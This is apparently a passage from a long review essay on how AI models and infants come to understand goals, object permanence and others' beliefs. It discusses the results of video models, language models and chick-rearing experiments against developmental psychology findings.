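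The comparison to a library catalogue describes a base model rather well. It fits less well once developers have trained a model on the results of its own actions and connected it to tools, because such a model, unlike a catalogue, can try a second search when the first one fails. GPT-6 Astra's notes on environments it had never seen before also look a lot like building new models of the world.

Some AI agents set themselves new goals in an MIT study that left them on a simulated island with nothing to do, as Wright (2026) reported in October 2026 in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.7, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), and over 30 hours some of them set out to climb the highest point, drew constellations in blocks and invented a game like "the floor is lava". Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026) adds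 that the 13 agents did better on some practical tasks afterwards. No one gave them these goals on the island, but children's games and castaway stories are common in text, and Claude had also been through post-training. The study suggests that playing can help a model that has already had this training, but it doesn't show where the playfulness came from.

### What a capable agent must contain

Two mathematical results seem at first to favour the acting position. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which keeps making good decisions as conditions change must have learned a causal model of whatever generates its data. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, similarly proved that an agent which can achieve many different goals must have learned a world model. They define a world model as an estimate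 of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state.

Their proof recovers the estimate from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's door button works 70% of the time. Offer the robot a choice between two goals: the door opens on at most k of the next 100 presses, or it opens on more than k. A good agent will choose "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 onwards, so the point where it switches gives away the probability. For less than perfect agents, the error has a limit:

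error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true value when n = 101, but only within 0.22 when n = 11. Agents that pursue longer goals must therefore have better models. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only ever aims at the next state, one can learn nothing useful about P from its choices.

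The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, that the agent can see the whole state, and that it can get from any state to any other. The agent must also come close to the best possible success rate on every goal in a large set. No real language model meets these conditions exactly.

The proof applies to any agent that is capable enough, whether its world model came from trial and error, from reading or from its designers. The agent is given its goals as instructions, so the theorem concerns the ability to achieve goals, not the tendency to have them. It also shows only that capable agents contain world models, not that anything containing a world model is an agent.

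### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive training can succeed on problems that call for experiments. This is evidence that acting is not the only way to learn how to act.

Lampinen and colleagues' first task is like a panel of five dials, A to E, whose hidden connections change each time. An expert program turns each dial once to see which others move. It is then told to make one dial read as high as possible, and chooses the best dial to turn. The researchers trained a network only to imitate recordings of the expert, and in every recording, turning D had no effect on E. They then let the network turn the dials itself on panels where D strongly affected E. The network found the connection and used it, with results close to the best possible. Its choices matched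 the expert's more closely than simpler rules did, such as repeating whatever had given the highest reading. In a harder version with ten dials, a cue showed which five mattered, and the network tested the right five even in combinations it had never seen.

They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which objects earned a reward, by changing an object and seeing whether picking it up earned one. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could work out that the third feature mattered in a new case, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

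Text describes many experiments that other people carried out, along with explanations of the results. As Lampinen and colleagues put it, the data in a scientific paper don't become merely observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it. A constructivist can fairly reply that somebody still had to act. But the learner didn't have to be the one who acted, at least during training.

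The learner had to act in the test, because watching alone would not have revealed the new connections. The problems were also small and tidy, and Lampinen and colleagues say that active learning is often more efficient. Later evidence in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) fits this. In its task, people and language models try objects on a machine to find out which ones set it off. Adults are usually bad at spotting that two objects must be there together, but they improved substantially when they could choose their own tests. Some of the best language models came close to people in working out the rule, but they often used less efficient tests.

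### What is left of the position

The claim that acting teaches a system about its own mistakes holds up better than the stronger claim that a system can't learn what goals are or how to pursue them without acting. The stronger claim looks false for language models and doubtful for infants.

Suppose a model learns a 100-step task by imitating recordings of an expert, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If it can't recover from errors, it will finish the task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The recordings won't help much with recovery, because the expert never made those errors. Feedback on the model's own attempts does help, because those attempts include the situations its mistakes lead to. Recovery matters here because being goal-directed partly means adjusting when things go wrong. Text does include many accounts of people making and fixing mistakes, such as when debugging, and a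 model can learn from them. How much it learns about recovering from its own mistakes depends on how closely they resemble the ones in the text.

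## Whether object permanence can be learned without being built in

Object permanence, the expectation that things still exist when nobody can see them, is the clearest test of the three positions. It is easier to define than having a goal or a model of oneself, and researchers can show a machine the same displays that Baillargeon showed infants. They can also know everything the machine has seen before, which they can't know about an infant. *Origins of Knowledge* points out that the infant findings fit both very early learning and knowledge that needs no learning.

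If a network that starts with random weights learns from ordinary video to expect hidden objects to persist, then a learner doesn't need to start with that expectation, though infants might still be born with it. Designers always build some structure into a network, so what they built in matters as much as how well the network scores.

### A network that starts out with objects

In the machine version of a violation-of-expectation test, a network watches part of a video and predicts what comes next. Its "surprise" is the error in that prediction. Researchers make pairs of videos that match except that something impossible happens in one of them, and calculate

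surprise score = error on the impossible video − error on the possible video

A positive score counts as correct, so random guessing would score 50%. The network's weights stay fixed during the test, so repeated exposure cannot weaken its response to one display or strengthen its response to another. This removes the main objection to the rotating-screen experiments.

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, trained a network called PLATO on 300,000 short computer-generated videos of things rolling, falling and colliding, about 52 days' worth. For every frame, the researchers supplied masks showing which pixels belonged to which object, and labels that tracked each object from one frame to the next, so PLATO did not have to work out what the objects were. They also trained a comparison network that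 had the same capacity for representing each image but treated the scene as a single whole.

| What the test videos violate | PLATO | Network without objects |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity (things don't jump from place to place) | 89% | 71% |
| Persistence (hidden things don't vanish) | 68% | 51% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Unchanging shape and colour | 66% | 49% |
| Inertia | 73% | 69% |

PLATO also did well on another team's version of the rotating screen, which it had never seen, scoring 97% on one set of videos and 79% on another. It needed only 28 hours of training video to do well overall. It failed without any training, so the masks alone were not enough.

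Both sides can cite this result as support. PLATO learned that objects persist, as an empiricist would hope, but only with the help of something like Spelke's object system. The labels helped especially, because they matched each object in one frame to the same object in the next.

### Learning from ordinary video

V-JEPA, a model from Meta, gets no masks or labels. Its encoder turns a video into an internal representation. During training, the program hides a block of the video, and the model's predictor has to fill in the encoder's representation of what was there. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a version trained on about two million videos, many of them tutorials on tasks like cooking. It scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, but only 66% and 62% on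 two other benchmarks.

On object permanence, a smaller version scored 86%, 71% and 72% on the three benchmarks, while untrained networks scored between 51% and 54%. It did no better than untrained networks on solidity or collisions. Even a model trained on just 128 hours of unique video, roughly what a baby sees while awake over two weeks, scored over 70% on every property in IntPhys, although training repeated the video about 2,000 times.

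The designers still chose what the network had to predict. A network that predicted pixels instead of representations did little better than an untrained one. Garrido and colleagues also picked the length of video that gave each model its best score on each property, so all these scores are best cases. But they supplied nothing about objects, and they concluded that a system does not need hardwired core knowledge to understand intuitive physics.

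Tutorial videos are not much like what a baby sees, because someone has pointed the camera at whatever matters. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, used 868 hours of video, about three months of waking life, from cameras worn by 34 young children. Their network is given one full frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, but the network needs the few visible patches of the second to infer what moved.

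The researchers find an object by shifting one small patch of an image and checking what else the network predicts will move with it. The resulting outlines are about as good as those from several networks trained on human labels. The network also scored close to 100% at predicting what happens when a hand pushes or lifts something. A version trained on 132 hours of one child's video did nearly as well on most tasks.

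The network therefore learned much of what PLATO's designers had to supply. The researchers still designed the procedure for finding objects, which assumes that whatever moves together is one thing. The result also doesn't yet extend to object permanence, which Aw and colleagues say they left out of their physics test because it requires remembering more than two frames.

### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simple scenes of IntPhys with 344 realistic ones, shown in 1,416 videos. Objects stay hidden for longer, and they often disappear because the camera turns away. The scores below are each model's best from several runs.

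| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, its successor | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, a video model from NVIDIA | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chatbot | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | 96.4% |

The chatbots in this comparison are out of date, but the video models had not improved much by late 2026. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports scores between about 55% and 68% for classifiers trained to predict the answer from the internal states of several video models. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, November 2026) reports 57.9% for a large V-JEPA 2 tested in the same way. The human raters were not infants, though, and a five-month-old might do no better than the networks.

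Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested whether training on video closer to what a child sees would help. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three small children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. They suggest that networks may also need information about their own movements, as a child has when it turns its head and its view of the room changes.

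This experiment gives the suggestion little support, though the suggestion is reasonable. In the same test, V-JEPA 2 scored 52% after training on more than 1.7 million hours of video. Every network scored close to chance, so the test can't show which training data is better. As Su and colleagues acknowledge, 472 hours is also far less than a child sees.

### Does the score measure permanence?

A network can get a high score without expecting anything in particular about hidden objects. Hristov and colleagues showed V-JEPA 2 videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In half the videos the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in the other half it kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the gap, but the network's average error, used as a measure of surprise, was higher for stopping in both the platform and gap videos. A researcher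 who tested only the gap would have concluded that the network understood support.

The error can also come from the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026, *Probing Where Surprise Happens*) trained a V-JEPA model on children's-eye video and compared its error over the whole scene with its error at the spot where the violation happened. Early in training, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 video pairs. In 19 of those, the model was right by its whole-scene error but wrong by its error at the violation. By the end of training, the measures agreed on about 89% of pairs.

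*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested permanence more directly. Xie and Alanwar drew a ball moving across a scene, hid the strip it was moving along, and had V-JEPA 2's predictor fill in the strip. They then checked whether the result was closer to the encoder's representation of the scene with the ball or without it. In the second-largest model, the predictor included the ball in 92% of scenes just after it disappeared, but in none 0.27 seconds later. It did better when the ball had stopped before being hidden, but still included it in only 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last visible image would have included it in at least 97%.

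The predictor had the information it needed. When a box closed over the ball, a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's output what was in the box for the next three and a half seconds. The predictor made almost no use of this. (The setup matters somewhat. With most of the scene hidden as well, as in the original training, one of the three model sizes kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds.)

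These results weaken the conclusion that Garrido and colleagues drew from V-JEPA's 98%, but they don't show that object permanence can't be learned. When Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2 further on ordinary video, with blocks of the video hidden in the usual way, it kept track of a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds without a built-in concept of an object or special examples. But it still mostly lost track of stationary balls, so it had learned something closer to the rule that moving things keep moving than to object permanence.

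### Teaching it on purpose

A network learns permanence much more easily from examples designed to teach it. Xie and Alanwar gave the predictor 3,000 training steps on simple animations in which a ball goes into a box and the box later opens. Before this training, it predicted that the ball would be in a moving box in at most 5% of scenes. Afterwards, it did so in all of them, and in 85% to 97% when the background came from natural video.

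The new expectation tended to persist despite contrary evidence. When the end of a clip showed that the ball was no longer in a hidden strip, the network still mostly filled in the ball there for the first second and a half. The training also raised the model's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training without any boxes also raised the score, as did training in which nothing moved. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned permanence.

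In September 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*. They designed 150 kinds of scene, such as two marked boxes that close over different objects and swap places, and made 10,000 animations of each. Then they trained a video model on the animations and had it continue new examples. Twenty people compared its videos with those of 13 other models, and it came third, just behind two commercial systems.

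Its rating was 44 points below the leaders' on the Elo scale used in chess, so people would prefer the leaders' videos about 56% of the time. The ratings measure which videos people preferred, not how often any model got the physics right. The test scenes also came from the same 150 designs as the training scenes, which should have helped the model trained on those scenes.

In both studies the networks learned object permanence from data made by people who already understood it. Those people supplied a prior through the training data instead of the architecture. The results show that the networks can represent permanence, but not that they would discover it from whatever a child happens to see.

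### Does it help to act?

V-JEPA learns only by watching. If the acting position is right about physical knowledge, a model that tries things out should learn something more general. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, using pictures of small block towers and Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes in images and text.

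In one task, the model judged whether a tower was stable. In others, it gave the distance to move a misplaced block. Some copies were trained by reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each picture and a reward that depended on the resulting tower. Others learned by imitating correct answers. Both groups did about equally well on the tasks they had practised. On judging stability, the reinforcement learning group scored 0.94 out of 1 and the imitation group 0.97. The imitation group also did better on the hardest task, lifting a block from the floor to the top of the tower, scoring 19.9 out of 20 against 17.3.

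Neither trial and error nor imitation produced learning that reliably carried over to new tasks. Models that had practised nudging the top block and then had to judge stability scored 0.79 after trial and error and 0.62 after imitation. But when models that could place a block in two dimensions had to place one in a single dimension, those trained by trial and error scored 5.4 and those trained by imitation scored 19.3. That gap was partly because the trial-and-error models kept giving two numbers when the task asked for one. As with V-JEPA 2, the knowledge seemed to be inside the network, since a classifier could read a tower's stability from its internal activity.

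The model acted only in a limited sense. It gave one answer per picture and received a score, but it never watched a tower fall, whereas a child who knocks one over sees which block went first. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for its own attempts is not enough by itself to produce general physical understanding. Because the experiment was about balance, it doesn't show whether lifting a cloth to find a toy teaches object permanence.

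### Chicks raised in virtual worlds

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a human baby. A chick will become attached even to a virtual object and try to rejoin it when it disappears, so researchers can tell where the chick expects the object to be.

Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised each one among screens that showed a single object moving around a room. For four days nothing passed in front of the object. Then two virtual barriers appeared, and the object went behind one. All eight chicks spent more time near the correct barrier during the next minute. In a harder version, one barrier slid over the object and carried it to the side. Seven of the eight chicks still chose correctly, whereas V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos both lose track of a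 ball in a moving box.

In a second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world that violated object permanence. Whenever the object went behind one barrier, it came out from behind the other. The chicks saw this thousands of times and never saw the object reappear normally. When tested, all four still waited by the barrier where the object had disappeared, just like four chicks raised in a normal world.

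A learner that followed Bayes' rule would have come to accept that objects can teleport. Suppose it began with odds of a billion to one against this, or about 30 bits, and each unexpected reappearance provided one bit of evidence for it. About 30 reappearances would bring it to even odds. The chicks may therefore have been unable to represent the alternative at all, which amounts to a prior of zero. Or they may have stopped learning about how objects behave soon after hatching, as Wood and colleagues suspect.

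The chicks might also just have gone to where they last saw the object, without any belief about where it was. The sliding barrier test counts against this, because the barrier carried the object to a new place, but the chicks from the teleporting world never took that test. Each group also had only four chicks, so the finding needs repeating.

Experience still matters. Wood and colleagues report that chicks raised with objects that jump about in plain view have impaired object permanence. Chicks' expectations are also uneven. According to *Thinking chickens*, two-day-olds can pass some tests with completely hidden objects, but chicks find it hard to predict where a ball will end up from the direction it was going. They do better when the hidden object is a social partner.

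Chicks also seem to have a head start in recognising objects. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes an experiment that raised chicks and artificial agents in the same virtual worlds. In it, 87% of the chicks learned to recognise their object from new angles, compared with 5% of the agents.

The best evidence that evolution can build in object permanence comes from chicks. It is weaker evidence that evolution did so in humans because, unlike a human baby, a chick has to follow its mother within days of hatching. The chicks' expectation also may not be innate in the strictest sense. Wood and colleagues suggest that it forms before hatching, through retinal waves like those Spelke describes in fetal mice. If so, the chick's brain learns from examples it generates itself, much as V-JEPA 2 learned from animated boxes.

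### What text can carry

A language model that learns only from text never sees anything disappear. The closest human comparison is with people born blind, who learn about visible things mostly from other people's words. In 2019, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and a colleague asked sighted adults and adults born blind to sort animals by appearance. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and texture, but agreed much less about colour.

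This is hard to explain if blind people simply remember descriptions, because colour is the easiest of these to put into words. Bedny's team concluded that they mostly work out how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. If you know that something is a bird, you can infer feathers and a beak, but not whether it is brown or green. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compare this to language models, which can learn from text how concepts relate to one another but not what the things themselves look like.

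Object permanence should be easy to learn from text, since it is a general rule that follows from almost everything people write. If someone puts their keys in a drawer on page one and takes them out on page nine, the keys existed in between. Blind people are not a good test of whether words alone are enough to learn it, because they have also learned about objects by touch, for example by putting down a cup and picking it up again.

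A chatbot that can explain object permanence may still be unable to use it. Explaining the rule takes only general knowledge, but finding a hidden object requires updating its location whenever something moves. In 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster tested this kind of tracking using only text. They told language models what was in each of several boxes, described things being moved around, and asked what was in each box afterward. Models trained mainly on ordinary text tended to repeat the original contents, while models also trained on a lot of computer code could often track the changes.

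Following an object in a video is even harder. Garrido, Bordes and their colleagues tested chatbots that were trained on text containing many statements that things don't vanish when they go behind a wall. The chatbots still scored close to chance at spotting videos where things did vanish, possibly because they had trouble perceiving the scene rather than because they didn't know the rule.

Text removes much of that difficulty. "She put the coin in the blue box" names a coin and a box and refers to a woman, and when the next sentence mentions "the coin", it is usually the same one. The nouns pick out objects for a language model, roughly as the masks and labels did for PLATO. A language model can therefore learn that objects persist without a built-in concept of an object, but it learns from text by writers who could already tell one object from another.

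## Whether text teaches a model to read goals and beliefs

Nobody can see a goal or a belief, whereas an object that rolls behind a screen was visible beforehand. An observer has to infer goals and beliefs from how an agent behaves or learn them from what people say. Infants who can't yet follow speech can rely only on behaviour. A model that learns from text never sees anyone move, but writers constantly describe what people want and think.

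### Goals shown in motion

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned the infant experiments on agents into animations, so that researchers could test infants and machines on the same material. The agents are plain shapes without eyes or limbs that move around a grid with walls. Each test starts with eight videos in which an agent behaves consistently, followed by an ending that either fits this behaviour or does not. In the version of Woodward's reaching test, an agent goes to the same object eight times when it could go to either of two. The objects then swap places, and the agent goes either to the same object or to the place where that object used to be. The scoring works as it did for object permanence, so guessing would score 50%.

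Gandhi and colleagues also supplied 28,000 practice episodes, which separately teach the skills needed for the tests. In some, an agent finds its way around walls to a single object. In others, an agent keeps choosing the same one of two objects right beside it. To pass the Woodward-style test, a network has to combine what it learns from both kinds of episode.

None of the networks succeeded. Two scored 48% because they mostly predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. Another scored 26%, worse than guessing, because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place. All of them did well at predicting that agents take short routes.

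*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) then compared three such networks with 11-month-olds, who watched the animations at home over video calls. The main experiment included 288 sessions with 58 infants.

| Ending that might surprise an observer | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent switches to the other object | Surprised | Not surprised, or surprised by a change of place instead |
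| An efficient agent takes a needless detour | Surprised | Surprised |
| An agent that always took detours takes another | Unclear | Not surprised |
| The agent switches objects, compared with a newcomer choosing that object | No clear difference | No difference |
| The agent switches objects although it could still reach the old one | Not surprised | One network surprised, probably for another reason |
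| The agent fetches a key it no longer needs | Not surprised | Surprised, but only in the simplest scenes |

The networks failed the most basic test of goal attribution, but the infants passed only two of six tasks, and their result for object goals was barely significant (p = 0.049). The infants reacted so mildly that an observer who was never surprised would have matched them more closely than any of the networks did. Stojnić and colleagues suspect that some tasks confused the infants, for example because the walls changed between the first videos and the ending.

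### Building in the answer

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that uses inverse planning and learns about each agent from the agent's behavior. The program scored between 96% and 99.7% on the benchmark's five main groups of tasks.

One thing the program estimates is which of two objects the agent prefers. Suppose it starts by treating both choices as equally likely, which it does by counting one imaginary past choice of each object. After the agent has chosen the blue object eight times out of eight, the probability that it will choose blue again is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.9. For a new agent, the probability starts again at 0.5.

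It also estimates how efficient the agent is, using this rule for the probability of taking step a from position s:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / [sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′)) over all possible steps a′]

Here Q(s, a) is minus the effort required by the easiest route to the goal that begins with step a, and β measures the agent's efficiency. If the easiest route through one step takes one unit less effort than the easiest route through another, an agent with β = 2 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to take the first step. An agent with β = 0 moves at random. When an agent wanders, the program lowers its estimate of β and so assigns a higher probability to further wandering.

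The designers told the program where everything was, which steps were possible, and how keys and locks worked. They also gave it a list of possible goals, all of them objects, so it assigned zero prior probability to the agent wanting to return to a place. Its high score on the Woodward-style task shows that these assumptions produce the right answers, but the task was meant to test one of them, that agents pursue objects rather than places. *AGENT* (2021), which introduces a similar benchmark, reports the same trade-off. Its planning-based model beat a learned one but needed built-in physics and an accurate 3D reconstruction of each scene.

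Later networks passed some of the tasks that the first ones failed. Hein and Diepold's 2022 video transformer scored 80.8% on the Woodward-style task, according to *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024). But it scored 49.2% on keeping track of which agent had which preference, and *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* reports that the network tends to exploit peculiarities of its training data.

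Bortoletto and colleagues' own network, IRENE, showed the reverse pattern, scoring 74.9% on keeping track of agents and 48.5% on the Woodward-style task. It is hard to see how a network could track which agent has which preference without expecting agents to have preferences. Perhaps IRENE just makes less confident predictions about new agents. The researchers also made the tasks easier for IRENE by giving it the type, shape, colour and position of every item in each frame instead of the video itself.

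Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, measured how much a single concept helps a network predict behaviour. They trained two networks to predict where an actor would go after two objects swapped places. People and animals always went to the same object as before, while things like suitcases always repeated their earlier path. One network also received the label "animate" or "inanimate" for each actor, without being told what the label meant. With 320 training examples, the labelled network predicted perfectly, while the unlabelled network reached about 80%. In a longer version of the task with new actors, the unlabelled network reached only 65%.

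This comparison favours the labelled network, because the label reveals half of the rule. In a fairer version, both networks saw whether each actor could move by itself. One first learned to sort actors into animate and inanimate, using correct answers from the researchers, and then learned to predict. The other had to learn everything at once, and its accuracy rose from about 60% to 85% as the researchers added data. As with other built-in knowledge, having the concept first seems to reduce the amount of data a network needs, and more data seems able to make up for not having it.

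### Newer models and plainer shapes

Treger and Ullman also tested general-purpose models that take in both images and text and were not trained specifically for the task. Each video showed a person or animal going to one of two objects, or a pendulum pushing something like a ball towards one. After the objects swapped places, the models chose between two pictures of what would happen next. The scores are percentages, based on 100 videos of each kind.

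| | Person or animal goes to the same object | Pushed item goes to the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |

These models are no longer the latest, but two of them did at least as well as adults on the task that the networks of 2021 failed. Opus 4.6 usually expected a repeated path, both for people and animals (63 videos out of 100) and for pushed items (94 out of 100). Of these models, only Qwen 3.5 Plus clearly treated people and pushed items differently and got both right. The models learned from images as well as text, so these results don't show what text alone can teach. The actors were also drawings of familiar things, such as a girl or a dog, so a model that recognises a girl walking to a cake can use what it learned from text about girls and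 cakes.

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) used animations of two trapezoids pushing circles around a space with obstacles. The animations are modelled on a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers see moving triangles as characters chasing one another. People identified the trapezoids' goals 78% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and an inverse planning program that ignored physics both did worse.

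The best program combined inverse planning with a physics simulator. It guessed the agents' goals, their strength and whether they were friends, simulated what would happen, and compared the result with the video. It did about as well as people in three of the four kinds of scene. In the fourth, where the agents wanted to take the same circle to different places, it scored 59%, while people scored 76%. A neural network trained on these animations never classified the agents in such scenes as rivals. Two agents pulling on the same circle move together, so a network that relies on motion cues can misclassify them as cooperating.

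Researchers can also remove the body with point-light displays, which show only dots at a moving person's joints. People readily recognise someone walking or dancing from these dots. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, asked GPT-5 and five other models to choose between three descriptions of each display. The models were right about 34% to 41% of the time, when guessing would give 33%, while two human raters averaged 93%. The test probably underestimates the models, because they saw only eight small, consecutive frames of each clip. Even so, they did poorly with a kind of motion that newborns already prefer.

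Models do better when the scene contains more clues. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a test that uses recordings from people's wearable devices, including video, sound and digital activity. The best model picked the wearer's goal from a list 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When the models had to come up with a goal themselves, only 55% of their suggestions were relevant.

### Beliefs in stories

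The standard test of whether someone understands beliefs is a story. In the version that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard. While he is out, his mother moves it. Where will Maxi look for it? Children under about four usually name the place where the chocolate is now, while older preschoolers usually name the cupboard. Psychologists call this a false-belief task. The right answer differs from the truth, so a child can't pass by just reporting where the chocolate is. (Versions for toddlers, which rely on looking, have had trouble replicating.)

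The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported early in 2023 that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of such stories, about as many as nine-year-olds. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman (not the Ullman who wrote with Treger) changed a few words so that the bag was transparent. GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it was full of chocolate.

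This failure shows that the model had a strong prior for the story's usual ending, which the word "transparent" didn't shift enough. The model may still have represented beliefs but failed to connect transparency with what Sam could see. Asking it whether Sam could see the popcorn would help distinguish this from having no representation of beliefs. Passing the usual version also shows little, because textbooks and websites have repeated such stories, with their answers, for forty years. Altered versions become less informative too once researchers publish them and they end up in training text.

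Kosinski then made the test stricter. In the version published in 2024, each story came with three variants in which the character knew the truth, for instance because the container was open, and mirror images of all four. A model had to get all eight right. The GPT-3.5 model that had scored 93% now scored 20%, but GPT-4 scored 75%, about the same as six-year-olds. Ullman was therefore right about the model he tested, but his criticism applied much less to GPT-4.

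James Strachan and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities in 2024, and compared the models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and indirect requests, but worse at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. When asked whether the speaker knew that the remark would hurt, GPT-4 tended to answer that it couldn't tell, but it was usually correct when asked which was more likely. Llama 2 had appeared to beat people on the same test, but follow-up questions suggested that it simply tended to answer that the speaker didn't know. The wording of a test can therefore make a model seem more or less capable than it is.

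Saying what a person believes is also easier than using that belief to predict or judge their behaviour. In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on short stories. In one, a shopper takes a tube of crisps to the till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always said correctly that she didn't know about the mould, but it was right only about half the time about whether she would pay for the crisps or report them. It did even worse at judging whether paying was reasonable.

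By 2026, the simple stories were no longer a useful test of the best models. *BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) describes most such childhood tasks, written out as text, as trivial for them. In *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions about the beliefs and feelings of characters in stories that 5- to 12-year-olds had also heard. The largest models' answers were most like those of the more able children, and the smallest models' mistakes were more like those of the less able children.

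### Looking for beliefs inside the network

To test whether small language models track what a character believes, Wentao Zhu and colleagues in 2024 trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity as they read false-belief stories. The probes could classify statements by whether the main character believed them and, separately, by whether they were true. When the researchers shifted the activity along the directions the probes had found, the models' answers changed. The models therefore seem to use this information, although the probes might be detecting something simpler, such as whether the character was in the room.

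Nikhil Prakash and colleagues worked out more of the mechanism in 2025. They gave Llama 3 70B stories in which two characters each fill a container, such as a bottle or a cup, and may or may not see what the other does. They swapped parts of the model's internal activity between stories and found that it labels each character, container and content by the order in which it appears. When asked what a character believes is in a container, the model uses these labels to look up the content that goes with that character and container. If one character can see the other, the model also retrieves what the observed character did.

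Nobody designed this method for keeping track of who knows what. It is much simpler than a theory of how people think, because these stories don't require the model to work out why anyone fills a cup. Pretraining may not fully explain the method, since the model had also been through post-training. Bortoletto's group reported in 2024 that representations of other people's beliefs become clearer in larger models and after fine-tuning.

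### How much of the human ability is in the text

In 2023, Sean Trott and colleagues tested how much of people's own performance on false-belief tasks could be explained by learning from text. They gave GPT-3 and human volunteers the same passages. Even after the researchers accounted for GPT-3's predictions, knowing whether the character saw the object move helped a good deal in predicting people's answers. It should not have helped if people pass only because they have absorbed the statistical patterns of language. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, even though it had read far more than anyone could in a lifetime.

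In 2026 Trott and colleagues repeated the test with 41 openly available models. About a third of them were sensitive to what the character knew. Larger models were more sensitive and predicted human answers better, but none fully accounted for those answers. A still larger model might, but that would show only that text contains enough information to account for them, not that children learn from text in the same way.

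Dhole's BabyReasoningBench comes closer to a child's situation, because it tests two small models trained on about as many words as a child might hear, including transcripts of adults talking to children. One was trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million, which a child hearing 20,000 words a day would reach in about 16 months and 14 years. The benchmark has 19 kinds of task, four of which are about false beliefs, with 11 questions for each kind.

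| False-belief task | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Sally–Anne story (a doll's marble moves while she is away) | 64% | 64% |
| Object moves while a character is away | 36% | 64% |
| Mixed set of stories | 64% | 82% |
| Story version of an infant looking-time test | 82% | 91% |

With only 11 questions per task, each answer changes the score by nine percentage points. If every question had two options, someone guessing would score at least 64% on a given task more than a quarter of the time. The results are clearer when the four tasks are combined. The larger model answered 33 of 44 questions correctly, which would be very unlikely by guessing. The smaller model answered 27 correctly, a score someone could plausibly get by guessing.

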